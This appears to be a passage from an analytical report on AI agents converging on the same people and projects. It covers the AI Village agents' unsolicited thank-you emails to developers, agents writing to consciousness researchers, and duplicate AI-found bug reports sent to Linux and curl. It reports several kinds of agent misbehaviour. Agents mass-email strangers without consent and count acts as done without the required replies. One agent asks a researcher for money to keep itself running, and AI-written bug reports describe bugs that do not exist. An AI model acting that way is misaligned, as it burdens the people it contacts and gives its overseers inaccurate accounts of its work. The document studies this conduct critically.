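### How reliable the story is

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the ten agents, wrote the narrative part of AI Digest's account of the week, and the page carries a warning that it may contain mistakes.

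The total number of emails is uncertain. The page puts it in the hundreds. It also gives running totals of 118 "verified acts" by 24 December and 157 by Christmas Day, but doesn't make clear whether these cover only Haiku or every agent in the village. Some of the acts may not have been emails to strangers, since one log entry is about having appreciated nine teammates. In Willison's extracts, Opus's sent folder held 59 messages after the one to Pike. If the 157 acts were all Haiku's, the two agents had sent about 200 emails between them, but if they were the whole village's, "hundreds" is an exaggeration.

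The recipients' fame is uncertain too. It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes an earlier version of the summary, in which the agents emailed "famous programmers". The current version has "developers and educators", which fits the known recipients better. GPT-5.2 thanked the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, and the only warm reply the summary mentions came from someone who runs a chair-caning business in Canada. A model summarising hundreds of emails will also tend to pick names that readers recognise, so a list of examples makes the recipients look more famous than they were.

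The order of events is also doubtful. According to the summary, Opus found van Rossum's complaint at 18:10 on Christmas Day, and the summary's other times appear to be in UTC. But according to the log, Opus didn't email van Rossum until 18:28 UTC (10:28 am Pacific time). Either the 18:10 time is wrong or van Rossum was complaining about an earlier email from a different agent. The time is more likely to be wrong, because Opus's reaction to the complaints mentions "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith didn't announce until the next day.

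The agents agreed most about the kind of act. Binksmith had asked for acts of kindness of any sort, and several agents on models from two companies settled on unsolicited thank-you emails. They agreed less about the kind of person to write to, because some of them kept to the initial division. Evidence that they agreed on particular people is limited to Eich and Torvalds. An instruction not to cluster on "the same attempt" doesn't specify whether it applies to the kind of act, the kind of person or the particular person, and the agents seem to have followed it only for the kind of person.

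The agents also overlooked the condition that recipients had to confirm their appreciation. Opus marked each act as complete after checking that the message had appeared in its sent folder. GPT-5.2 ended its note to the Carpentries with "No reply needed", even though the act would count only if they replied.

### The complaints and the rule

Pike was furious, and posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a reply that was mostly swearing. Van Rossum replied to the agents with one word, "Stop". Dan Abramov, a well-known JavaScript developer, asked Opus to tell the entire village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'", and to confirm that it had.

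On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anybody who hadn't contacted them first, and added the rule to their prompt. Half an hour later he extended it to GitHub, where the agents had begun preparing code contributions instead of emails. The agents dropped their campaigns, wrote a guide to kindness based on consent, and built a prototype website where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith for permission to launch it but had no answer by the end of the day.

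AI Digest's summary attributes the change to Abramov's and van Rossum's complaints and doesn't mention Pike. Binksmith, whom Willison quotes, said the reasons included Pike's reaction and other people's responses, which were more negative than the project had expected. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, and Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness* quotes his defence that the project lets people observe the agents' "proclivities". The rule protects recipients, but it also ends the best public record of whom agents choose to email unprompted.

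Willison objected that the project had let agents email strangers without human review. That objection applies equally to one email or 200, so it doesn't address whether many harmless messages can add up to a wrong.

### Two rejections from one charity

Binksmith conceded that the rule should have come sooner, when the agents were emailing organisations about poverty in November 2025. The agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and Claude Opus 4.1 built the benefits checker that the agents later said Heifer International had endorsed. A second goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game, led them to write to games journalists and podcast hosts.

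According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four Claude agents attempted about 300 emails in two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anybody, and roughly nine in ten attempts placed no burden on the intended recipient. By December, Opus had learned to find real addresses in records of software changes, so invented addresses no longer protected the people it tried to contact. An agent that gets better at finding addresses can impose a larger burden even if it chooses the same people.

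Heifer was the only charity that answered, and it answered twice. Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received an explicit rejection, from different representatives. At least two agents had therefore approached the same charity about the same tool, although they were working together and could have checked with each other first. If people wrote the replies, two members of staff each spent time turning down one product. (Kozobarich thought that the reply was probably automated, in which case the cost was close to zero.)

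This is a real duplicate, unlike the overlap between the December shortlists. But it is weak evidence about premise 2, because the agents shared a goal, a product and a chat. Two employees of a disorganised company could easily have done the same. We also don't know how many other charities received two or more emails, because they didn't reply.

The models differed more in how many emails they sent. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each, and OpenAI's o3 sent none. The Claude models contacted far more people than the others in both months. The burden on a target therefore depends on how readily a model contacts strangers as well as on whom it picks.

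### Letters from agents with separate operators

Only agents that don't work together can show independent convergence. In 2026 several researchers and writers reported letters that seem to meet this condition.

| Recipient | When | Model | Operator | What the letter was about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Shevlin, philosopher of AI | February | Claude Sonnet | Alexander Yue, a Stanford student | Shevlin's paper on AI mentality |
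| Cameron Berg, AI researcher | Some months after his October paper | Claude Opus 5 | Unknown | Berg's experiments on whether models report experiences |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | Summer | Not reported | Unknown | Money to keep the agent running |
| Bruce Schneier, security expert | Shortly before 2 September | Claude, according to the first of two letters | Unknown | What stops agents from using websites |
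| David Chalmers, philosopher of mind | By September | Not reported | Unknown | The nature of mind |

Three of the letters appear in *Study A.I. Consciousness?*, a September 2026 report by Cade Metz in The New York Times, which Tom's Guide summarises in *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*. The agent that wrote to Berg used the name Isabella Cognita and offered a first-person view that might help with Berg's research. The agent that wrote to Ord said he had "thought carefully about AI welfare economics" and asked for financial support. The letter to Shevlin is the one from February. Newspapers and websites were still retelling it in November, so a count of news stories would greatly overstate the number of letters.

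We know most about the letter to Shevlin because the agent's operator, Yue, came forward nearly a month later. He told Fast Company (*What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*) that he had written the agent in 306 lines of code. He gave it memory, web access and limited credit, and told it to decide what it wanted to do and "who it will become". The agent read philosophy papers, found a recent one by Shevlin on the subject it had been writing about, and emailed him. It also wrote to a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind, neither of whom replied. Shevlin replied, but the agent never read his message. Yue suspected an error, while Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* that the agent, called Aris, had used up its budget.

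This agent wrote to three people at three institutions. It seems to have chosen Shevlin more because his latest paper closely matched its own notes than because he is famous. Berg's case looks similar. His paper reported experiments on the exact question the letter raised, so someone searching for that question could find him without having heard of him.

Chalmers is different because he is one of the most famous philosophers working on consciousness, so almost any list of experts would include him. Antipov (2026), in *Впервые в истории*, relays a *Wired* interview and reports that Chalmers receives letters from self-described agents more and more often. One came from "Sammy Jankis", a name from the film *Memento*, and Chalmers found its arguments interesting enough to answer.

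The letters in the table went to five different people, so by themselves they aren't evidence of correlated targeting. For that we have to look at who received several letters:

- Schneier received two, but a delivery note after the first and the links in the second point to the same website. Both probably came from one agent.
- Ord received a second letter on 2 September. Kgomo reproduces part of it from a screenshot. The sender, "Sam Ellis", claimed to be an AI agent and a journalist, and was asking about agents that appeal to researchers for help or funding. That letter was a response to the earlier appeals.
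- Shevlin heard from more agents after he posted about the first letter on social media. They had seen the post and had follow-up questions, so they were following a visible choice, as in a cascade.
- Berg said that he had received "quite a lot" of these emails, as nra.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta apziņas pētnieki saņem dīvainus e-pastus no mākslīgā intelekta* (2026) reports in Latvian.

Berg and Chalmers are therefore the best candidates for real convergence, but neither gave a number. "Quite a lot" could mean ten or two hundred, and it could include several messages from the same operator.

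### Who really chose the recipient

An operator can steer an agent towards a recipient without the recipient finding out. Yue says he didn't name Shevlin, but his prompt asked the model who it would become, which points a model towards questions about its own nature. We don't know the prompts in the other consciousness cases. Antipov says the letter Chalmers received can't count as evidence of the machine's own initiative, because nobody has said who set up the agent or asked it to make contact.

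Steering by operators could even produce the convergence. People who run experiments on AI consciousness read the same papers and follow the same philosophers. If ten of them each suggest that an agent write to Chalmers, he gets ten letters because the operators read the same work, not because the agents share a model's weights. Separate operators don't necessarily choose independently, particularly after a story like Shevlin's has been in the news.

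Some of the senders may also be people. Before Yue came forward, Landymore pointed out in *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him* that a person could have written Shevlin's letter or told an agent to write it. There was a recent precedent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a security flaw had let human developers control supposedly autonomous accounts. When a reader raised the same suspicion about the letters to Schneier, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both read like AI. That suggests a model wrote them, but a person could still have picked the recipient.

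Schneier's own explanation is that the training data present him as someone to write to about security, which doesn't require anyone to have steered the agent towards him. This fits the first letter fairly well, because the agent reported sending only seven messages, so it wasn't emailing every security expert it could find. But a web search for people who write about computer security would also turn up Schneier, and the letters don't show how the agent found him. Asking copies of Claude without web access to name someone to write to about security would help to separate the two explanations.

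### Famous people's letters make the news

We know of these cases only because somebody publicised them, and famous recipients are much better placed to do that. Suppose agents write to 1,000 people, of whom 20 are well known. If half of the well-known people publicise the letter and 1% of the others do, there will be ten stories about the well-known 2% and roughly ten about everybody else. The published cases are therefore poor evidence for premise 3, because they would look much the same whether agents favoured famous people or chose at random.

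In at least one clear case, agents wrote to somebody obscure. Jay, the founder of DB Pro, describes in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* how two agents contacted him after he commented on Hacker News on 18 August 2026. His comment was one of more than a thousand in its thread. The agents had found it, read the product's website and tracked down his address. One offered competitor research and the other marketing help.

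We can't tell whether Jay's two emails were a coincidence without knowing how many emails the agents sent. Suppose that each agent independently chose 100 of 1,000 commenters at random and wrote to them. On average, 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 people would hear from both, even though the agents shared no preference. It wouldn't be surprising if one of those ten wrote a blog post.

Jay's case does show that an agent can start with a piece of text and then find its author, rather than starting with a famous name as Opus did. People who post publicly about what they are working on may receive mail from agents even if they are little known.

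### Agreeing on the subject

In several of these letters, agents with a free or nearly free choice of subject wrote about their own minds. This similarity is easier to see than the pattern in whom they wrote to. Shevlin said that models talk about consciousness because people do, and the models learned from people's writing. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gave a narrower explanation. He thought Claude had in effect been told to adopt the persona of a curious assistant unsure whether it is conscious, and could just as well have adopted another.

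If either is right, agents can flood a small field without having any unusual preference among the people in it. Suppose that half of all agents with a free choice of subject take up consciousness, and that one in ten of those writes to the same philosopher. That philosopher gets 5% of the agents' letters. If only 1% of people with a free afternoon take up consciousness, and they choose this philosopher just as often, the philosopher gets 0.1% of their letters. The agents' share is 50 times as large, even though they choose among philosophers the same way people do.

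These percentages are invented, but the mechanism could matter more than fame for people like Berg and Shevlin. It would also be harder to spot in an experiment that supplies the task, because the agents converge when they choose what to do, and asking them to find an expert on consciousness makes that choice for them. The prompts in Yue's experiment and the AI Village left the choice to the agents.

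### How far the cases support the premises

The cases differ a good deal in what they can support, as the table shows.

| Case | Premise 2 (choosing alike) | Premise 3 (salient targets) | Premise 4 (not spreading out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, December | Some support for related models, but they shared a chat | Good support from Opus's log, less from the list of recipients | Some support, because shortlists overlapped despite the instruction |
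| AI Village, November | Very little, because it was one campaign | Very little | Some support, because two agents contacted one charity |
| Shevlin | None from the first letter | Weak, because the topic explains the choice | Some support from the agents that followed his post |
| Berg | Suggestive, if the senders were separate | Weak, because the topic explains the choice | Suggestive |
| Chalmers | Suggestive, with models unknown | Consistent with it | Suggestive |
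| Ord | None | Consistent with it | None, because the second letter was about earlier ones |
| Schneier | None, because there was probably one sender | Consistent with it | None |

The December run is the strongest case for premise 4 because the agents had been told to split up and had a chat in which to arrange it. Agents with separate operators usually have neither the instruction nor the chat. But the ten agents in that run also had reasons to think alike that agents with separate operators lack, including a common goal and access to each other's messages.

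Berg or Chalmers could improve this evidence considerably by going through their inboxes and recording each letter's date, the model it named, any clue to the operator, and whether it mentioned earlier coverage. Thirty letters from thirty operators, most naming Claude and arriving before the news stories, would be hard to attribute to publicity or coincidence. A count of letters from human strangers over the same months would help show how much of the mail was excess. Bug reports to software projects such as the Linux kernel are easier to count this way, because two reports of the same bug are recognisable as duplicates whoever sent them.

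## Duplicate bug reports sent to the same software projects

Software security provides the clearest record of separate parties converging. Many people now use AI tools to search programs for flaws, and software projects often receive reports of the same flaw from several of them within days. Most of these people chose the project themselves and used a model only to search it, whereas some agents decide for themselves whom to write to.

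The best-documented case is the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and every Android phone. Its *maintainers* are developers who each look after part of the code and decide which changes to accept.

### Why reporters can't see each other's reports

A *vulnerability* is a bug that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent. Announcing one before a fix exists would help attackers, so people who find one have traditionally reported it to a *private security list*, an email address that reaches only a small group of trusted people. The Linux kernel's list goes to security officers who verify the report and help release a fix, according to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. Everyone involved then keeps the bug secret until an agreed date, usually when the fix is ready. This period is called an *embargo*. Openwall hosts a private list for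 Linux distributors and keeps a log of past reports. Four reports from March 2026 stayed private for between 2 and 50 days.

An embargo hides a bug from other reporters as well as from attackers. Suppose Ann reports a bug to a project's private security list on Monday, and the fix comes out a week later. On Wednesday, Ben finds the same bug, searches the public archives, finds nothing and writes to the list. Only the people on the list know that Ann reported it first. Willy Tarreau, who is on the kernel's security list, wrote in *What constitutes disclosure of a kernel vulnerability?* (2022) that he used to favour opening such a list's archives after a delay, but had changed his mind because of the material that reporters send in. A delayed archive wouldn't have helped Ben, because he searched before the fix came out.

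### From two reports a week to ten a day

In comments on the Linux news site LWN in March 2026, Tarreau described the list's growth. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* summarises those comments.

| Period | Reports to the list | What they were like |
|---|---|---|
| About two years earlier | 2–3 a week | Written before the rise in AI reports |
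| The previous year | About 10 a week | False AI reports made up the increase |
| Early 2026 | 5–10 a day | Mostly correct, with duplicates every day |

The team had to bring in more maintainers to cope. Tarreau said that daily duplicates had never happened before, and that the people who sent them were using the same tools or slightly different ones.

Other developers soon described the same problem. In late April Clemens Lang of Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, wrote that several independent groups using language models had reported the same issue while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the kernel's stable releases, replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the kernel was getting duplicates from different groups in the few days it took to merge a fix. On 6 May Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation*, an email thread about the kernel's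 reporting guide, of up to three reports of one issue within two days. On 8 May Tarreau said there had been about one duplicate a day over the previous week.

Linus Torvalds made the problem widely known on 17 May, when he announced a test version of Linux 7.1. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes his complaint that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Maintainers were spending their time forwarding messages or telling people that their bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier.

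Some of this duplication would have appeared even if the reporters had become no more alike, because more reports make more pairs that could match. A week with *n* reports has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the expected number of matching pairs is that figure multiplied by the overlap rate. Fifty reports a week make 1,225 pairs, so seven duplicates a week would imply an overlap rate of about 7 / 1,225 = 0.006. The old volume of three reports a week made only three pairs, so the same overlap rate would have produced roughly one duplicate a year.

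The calculation is rough because it ignores duplicates that arrive more than a week apart and treats every report as an independent draw. Still, it shows that a large increase in the number of people searching could have caused most of the jump from almost no duplicates to one a day. The jump is therefore weak evidence that AI tools are more likely than human researchers to find the same bugs as each other.

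### Treating AI-found bugs as public

On 6 May Torvalds proposed that the kernel project treat any security bug found with ordinary AI tools as public. An embargo is useful only while the reporter and the maintainers are the only ones who know about a bug. If one person can find it with a standard tool, so can others, including attackers. Secrecy then delays the fix without keeping the bug from attackers, and it stops other reporters from seeing that somebody has already reported it.

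A week earlier, Tarreau (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He thought an attacker wouldn't need a strong model, because a determined person could run a small one several times and help it search further.

Tarreau agreed with Torvalds only "99.9%", though. He had used such tools himself and knew that the result depended a lot on how the user worked with them, and even more on luck. He wanted to leave room for people who had put effort into guiding a model and might have found a bug that nobody else would. But he admitted that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional, "or they all do the same exceptional thing".

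Joshua Peisach, another participant in the thread, objected that a bug anyone could find in theory may be known to hardly anyone in practice, and that announcing it draws attention to it. Tarreau replied that if a language model has found a bug, one can find it again, so somebody else probably will and may already be exploiting it.

Tarreau's figures give Peisach some support. If the list received five to ten reports a day and one was a duplicate, 80–90% of reports were not. Most AI-found bugs had apparently reached the list only once, at least in the short time before a fix. Attackers who find a bug don't report it, and nobody can count them, so these figures don't refute Tarreau. But they do make "systematically", his word in the final rule, look too strong.

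Kroah-Hartman supported the rule for different reasons. He argued that all modern language models feed their output back into training, which makes it public, and that outside companies monitor the output in any case. The first claim is doubtful, because AI companies commonly promise business customers not to train on their data. The rule doesn't depend on either claim, because people can find the same bug separately without any leak.

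Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the change on 12 May. Under the new text, which Tarreau wrote, anyone who used AI to find a bug should treat it as public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Reporters should not publish a *reproducer*, the code or steps that trigger the bug, but should mention that they have one and let maintainers ask for it privately. Anyone unsure whether a bug is serious enough for the private list should still report it there.

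The guide already let people report a bug publicly if they had found it with a widely available scanner that anyone could run again, and Tarreau added "or use of AI-based tools" to that sentence. An ordinary scanner produces duplicates because it runs much the same checks for everybody. Language models vary from run to run, so it is more surprising that their users also report the same bugs.

Correct reports that weren't duplicates could also waste the security team's time. According to the same set of changes, most reports to the list concerned ordinary bugs that didn't belong there. The changes also included an instruction for experienced reporters to stop copying the security team on every message to a large group of maintainers.

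### What has happened since May

The maintainers don't appear to have published a count of duplicates from before and after the rule, and the indirect signs are mixed.

In November 2026 Torvalds merged a rewrite of the guide. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, reports that the new version keeps the rule and the sentence about bugs surfacing on the same day. If duplicates had almost disappeared, the team would have had less reason to keep either. The surviving sentence is weak evidence by itself, because much of the rewrite only moved paragraphs around. But Tarreau also expanded the rule on AI-found bugs, which suggests he still thought it necessary.

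The expanded rule splits a report in two. The reporter posts the fix and a description on the public lists, leaving out how to exploit the bug, and sends the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers with a pointer to the fix. A second person who finds the bug can then see that a fix exists. This works only if the second person checks the lists and the first has already posted, so it does little for two people who find the same bug within an hour of each other.

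Other requirements make careless reports harder to send. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that newcomers must send one report and wait for someone to confirm that it is in good shape before sending more. Maintainers will probably drop a report if the reporter leaves their questions unanswered for over a week. Reporters must also test their reproducers and any patch they propose. These rules may reduce the number of reports, including duplicates, but they don't make two careful reporters less likely to find the same bug.

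In May Tarreau was pleased that AI tools seemed to read the project's documents and follow them. By November he said that a fair number of reports showed no sign that the sender had seen the earlier version of the guide. He suggested that people had found the security list's address in two other documents, and he removed it from both. If he is right, a few lines of text led reporters, and perhaps their tools, to the same inbox.

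The number of bugs that people find has not fallen. Kroah-Hartman charted the number of vulnerabilities with official identifiers that developers fixed in each version of the kernel. According to *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian report on the chart, the average was about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19. The number passed 1,000 with version 7.0 and 1,500 with 7.2. The chart counts each fixed bug once, however many people reported it, so it doesn't measure how common duplicate reports are.

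More people also seem to be sending fixes. *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, a November article in Tom's Hardware, reports that one part of the kernel, BPF, received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. More fixes would help maintainers even if duplication stayed the same, though two people can also write the same fix.

### curl and the difference between false and duplicate reports

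The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, has had two separate problems with bug reports that news stories often treat as one. The first was false reports. The project used to pay a *bug bounty* of $500 for finding a minor vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one. LWN reports that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought people were sending AI-written reports hoping to win this money. He tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

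The slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, October 2026) analyse one of these reports. It attributed the bug to a function that didn't exist and described a crash that had never happened. Two people might send similar made-up reports, but neither would contain a bug that maintainers could fix.

curl ended the bounty at the start of February 2026. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, false reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and 15–16% of them turned out to be real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. A larger share than before described genuine bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Almost every reporter now used AI, and the project was getting very detailed duplicates of a kind that Stenberg thought humans couldn't have written.

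Better tools had therefore replaced false reports with duplicates. Duplicates should be fairly rare among false reports, because a model can invent a different bug each time. They should become more common as accuracy rises, because more of the reports then come from the limited set of bugs that exist. The order of events at both curl and the kernel fits this explanation.

Stenberg also asked on social media whether other projects had seen the same rise in the number and quality of reports, and people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said yes. The poll was informal and covered reports in general, so it doesn't show that all 27 have many duplicates.

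curl then ran something close to an experiment. It stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026. Stenberg (2026) expected a rush when it reopened, with many more duplicates than usual, because several people could have found the same bug during the month and waited. The rush didn't come. Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August 2026 counts seven reports in the first week, one of which was a new vulnerability.

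That is some evidence against very strong convergence, or at least against many people waiting to report the same findings. But reporters might have lost interest, turned to other projects or not noticed that curl had reopened. Stenberg didn't say how many of the other six reports were duplicates.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report its less serious vulnerabilities publicly. The policy resembles the kernel's, but it depends on the bug's severity rather than on how somebody found it. The curl team mainly hopes that more people will share the work.

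TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* links the kernel's trouble to the decisions of curl and the Internet Bug Bounty (a programme on the reporting platform HackerOne) to close or restrict their bounties. It also describes the reports to the kernel as useless, but most of them were correct, unlike the false reports that led curl to close its bounty. Removing the reward might discourage people who send invented bugs, but people who find real ones still have good reasons to report them.

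### How often people found the same bugs before AI

Duplicate discoveries are not new. Two research teams tried to measure them in 2017, partly because governments were debating whether to keep vulnerabilities secret so their own spies could use them. Keeping a flaw secret is riskier if somebody else will soon find it.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software including the browsers Firefox and Chrome and the phone system Android. They estimated that 15–20% of these were found independently at least twice within a year. For Android alone, the figure was about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

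Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, found a much lower figure. They studied about 200 vulnerabilities from a secret private collection. Only about 5.7% became public through somebody else's work within a year, and fewer than 1% did within 90 days.

The two results are compatible because they describe different bugs. Herr and colleagues studied bugs that people had reported to software makers, which are often easier to find. Ablon and Bogart studied a collection of bugs that skilled attackers considered worth keeping, and bugs that others found quickly would have been less likely to stay in it. They also couldn't count discoveries that others kept secret.

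We can put the kernel's figures in roughly the same form. If one of five reports in a day were a duplicate, they would describe four different bugs, and two people would have found one of them (25%). If one of ten were a duplicate, two people would have found one bug in nine (11%).

| Source of the bugs | Share found at least twice | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Secret collection (Ablon and Bogart) | Under 1% | 90 days |
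| Secret collection (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.7% | A year |
| Android (Herr and colleagues) | 14% | 60 days |
| All software studied (Herr and colleagues) | 15–20% | A year |
| Linux kernel list, May 2026 | Roughly 11–25% | A few days |

The share of duplicates on the kernel list is similar to that for reported bugs in 2017, but the repeats arrive within days instead of months. This must be partly because far more people are searching. The kernel figures are a maintainer's informal estimates, and the daily number of reports comes from about two months before the number of duplicates. If daily reports increased in between, the true share would be lower.

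Duplicates arrive close together partly because maintainers fix bugs quickly. Once they fix a bug, anyone searching the latest code can no longer find it, so nearly all duplicates have to arrive before the fix. Some reporters search older code, which would explain why Torvalds kept hearing about bugs from the previous month.

A shared starting point can also shorten the gaps. Whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, many researchers give the details to their models and ask them to find similar mistakes. Researchers who do this on the same day are likely to find the same bug that day, whichever model they use. The release of a more capable model could have a similar effect.

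### Shared models or easy bugs

Torvalds and Stenberg both attribute duplicates to people running the same tools. That is plausible, and it would be a direct example of premise 2, but people using different tools can also report the same real bug if it is easy to find.

In a small test, Tarreau asked a language model running on his own computer to look for one class of bug across all the kernel's networking code, without any hint about where to look. It found a bug that somebody else had recently published. If the first finder had used a large commercial model, as many do, then two quite different models found the same bug, which would favour the easy-bug explanation. But this was one search with one match, and Tarreau didn't say how many other bugs his model found or what the first finder had used.

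His remarks about luck count against Torvalds's account. If two runs of the same model often find different bugs, sharing a model doesn't guarantee duplicate reports. Duplicates would then come from the large number of runs, many of which find the easiest bugs.

We would expect an overlap rate of 0.006 if reporters drew at random from about 175 equally findable bugs. Developers fixed over 1,500 vulnerabilities in version 7.2 alone, so reporters probably weren't drawing evenly from everything there was to find. This comparison is very loose, because many of those fixes were for minor bugs that nobody would have sent to the security list. It also doesn't show whether the bugs that were reported were easy for everyone to find or only for certain models. Jo and colleagues had the same problem with exam questions, where a blind spot shared by every model looked like a set of hard questions.

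To separate the explanations, researchers need to know which model each reporter used. Suppose that two people using the same model find the same bug 6% of the time, and two people using different models do so 5% of the time. Nearly all the overlap would come from the bugs, shared prompts or habits common to all models, and switching models would hardly reduce it. If the second figure were 1%, the choice of model would matter a great deal. Stenberg says that reporters rarely name the model they used, so researchers can't calculate these rates from the reports that projects receive. They could instead run several models many times on one fixed version of the kernel. Testing human experts and older scanners on the same version would show how much of the remaining overlap is due to bugs that are easy to find.

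The reporters also choose the same projects before they find the same bugs. The kernel and curl are among the most widely used programs, and a flaw in either affects more people and brings its finder more credit than a flaw in an obscure program. People would choose these projects without AI, so the choice adds little to the evidence for premise 3, which concerns whom agents choose, and is no evidence of excess concentration. An agent told to "find a vulnerability in some open-source software" would have to choose the project itself, and we don't know how often it would pick curl.

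For premise 4, the case shows that researchers who can't see each other's reports keep duplicating them, even though the second person to report a bug usually gets no credit. The lack of credit gives them a strong reason to look where others don't, but either they don't try or their tools lead them back to the same bugs.

When maintainers fix a bug, they also limit this kind of crowding, because later searchers have to find something else. An expert who answers a letter, by contrast, may look like an even better choice to the next agent.

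## When many contacts become an unfair burden

Premise 5 is that the contacts add up to a burden on the target that no single agent sees. The Linux kernel's security team clearly had such a burden, because it had to bring in more maintainers. But sixty letters to a cryptographer could be a nuisance, a pleasure or a source of paid work. To judge which, we need to know how much time, attention or money she spends on them and how much she values them, as well as the number of letters.

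Volume, burden and value can vary separately. Sixty donations are as many contacts as sixty demands for free advice, but most charities would much prefer the donations. A high volume can also make the burden outweigh the value, because later contacts often add less value than earlier ones and cause more delay.

### Why delays grow faster than the mail

Suppose that somebody can handle 10 messages a day on average, and that messages arrive at random times. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time between a message's arrival and the moment the person has dealt with it is

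time in days = 1 / (messages the person can handle per day − messages that arrive per day)

At 8 messages a day, the delay is 1 / (10 − 8), or half a day. At 9.5 it is 1 / (10 − 9.5), or two days, so 19% more mail quadruples the delay. The person can keep up on average in both cases, but messages sometimes arrive in bunches, and at 9.5 a day there is hardly any spare time to catch up.

| Messages per day | Average time to clear one | Average number not yet cleared | Total delay that one more message causes to others |
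|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 | 2 days |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 | 9 days |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 | 38 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 | 990 days |

The last column is the number of daily arrivals divided by the square of the spare capacity, so at 9.5 messages a day it is 9.5 / 0.5² = 38. These 38 days are the total extra waiting, spread across many correspondents who each wait a little longer, and the sender who caused the delay never finds out. Above 10 messages a day, the backlog keeps growing. At 12 a day, about 60 messages would be waiting after a month.

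A sudden batch has a similar effect. In the earlier example, 200 agents sent 60 letters to their favourite recipient, whereas 200 human choosers would have sent 20. If the letters arrive together and the recipient already gets 8 other messages a day, leaving time for only 2 letters a day, answering 60 takes about 30 days and answering 20 takes 10. If the recipient already gets 9.5 other messages a day, there is time for only one letter every two days, and the backlogs take 120 and 40 days.

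The model assumes that the person answers everything, but many people skim their mail and delete most of it. The person's work grows only in proportion to the number of messages, while the waiting grows faster, and much of it falls on the other people who have written. The delay matters a great deal on a security list, where a report of a dangerous bug may sit behind many duplicates, and much less in a philosopher's correspondence.

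### Kind letters, bug reports and donations

A thousand kind letters take about 33 hours to read at two minutes each. A retired teacher might gladly spend a week on letters from former pupils, but a programmer with a deadline might not want ten. Frequency matters too. *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”* (Sanchez, 2014) discusses the remarks that women hear from strangers in the street. Sanchez finds a stranger's compliment pleasant because it happens perhaps once a month, while the same words are far less welcome to somebody who hears comments constantly, some of them menacing.

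When fifty reports describe the same real bug, the first has nearly all the value. A maintainer who needs 20 minutes to recognise each of the other 49 as a duplicate will spend about 16 hours on them. A few duplicates may still help, for example by including a clearer way to reproduce the bug.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a similar case, in which people pour pints of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes a pint overflow, so a person who knows the cart is full has no moral reason to add one. But those who gave earlier, with no reason to expect an extra pint, were right to give theirs. By this standard, a second reporter who can't see the first report has done nothing wrong. A reporter who knows about it has a positive reason to hold back, because a duplicate takes up a maintainer's time, while the extra pint is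 only wasted.

Fifty reports of fifty different real bugs may take a project more work than fifty reports of the same bug, because each bug needs its own fix. The reporters can't sensibly send them to other projects either, since a report about curl is of little use to the maintainers of Firefox. The project lacks the capacity to handle them all, so it needs more help rather than fewer reports.

Capacity also explains why the same amount of mail can be trivial for one target and crushing for another, and why the most famous target does not necessarily suffer most. If a celebrity gets 9.5 messages a day and has staff who can handle 100, the staff would clear each message in about five minutes of an eight-hour day, if we treat them as one very fast reader. A volunteer who maintains software alone, gets the same amount of mail and can handle 10 messages a day would take two days to clear each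 one, including the time it waits behind others.

Fifty donations to one charity are different again, because the fiftieth is normally worth as much as the first. (Tiny gifts may be an exception if they cost more to process than they bring in.) Any loss falls on the other suitable charities. If the donors had spread their gifts evenly over ten equally good charities, each would have received five, and the nine that got nothing may have had more urgent uses for the money. Similarly, when many people ask the same expert for advice, they may wait for an answer from someone too busy to give one while other good experts go unasked.

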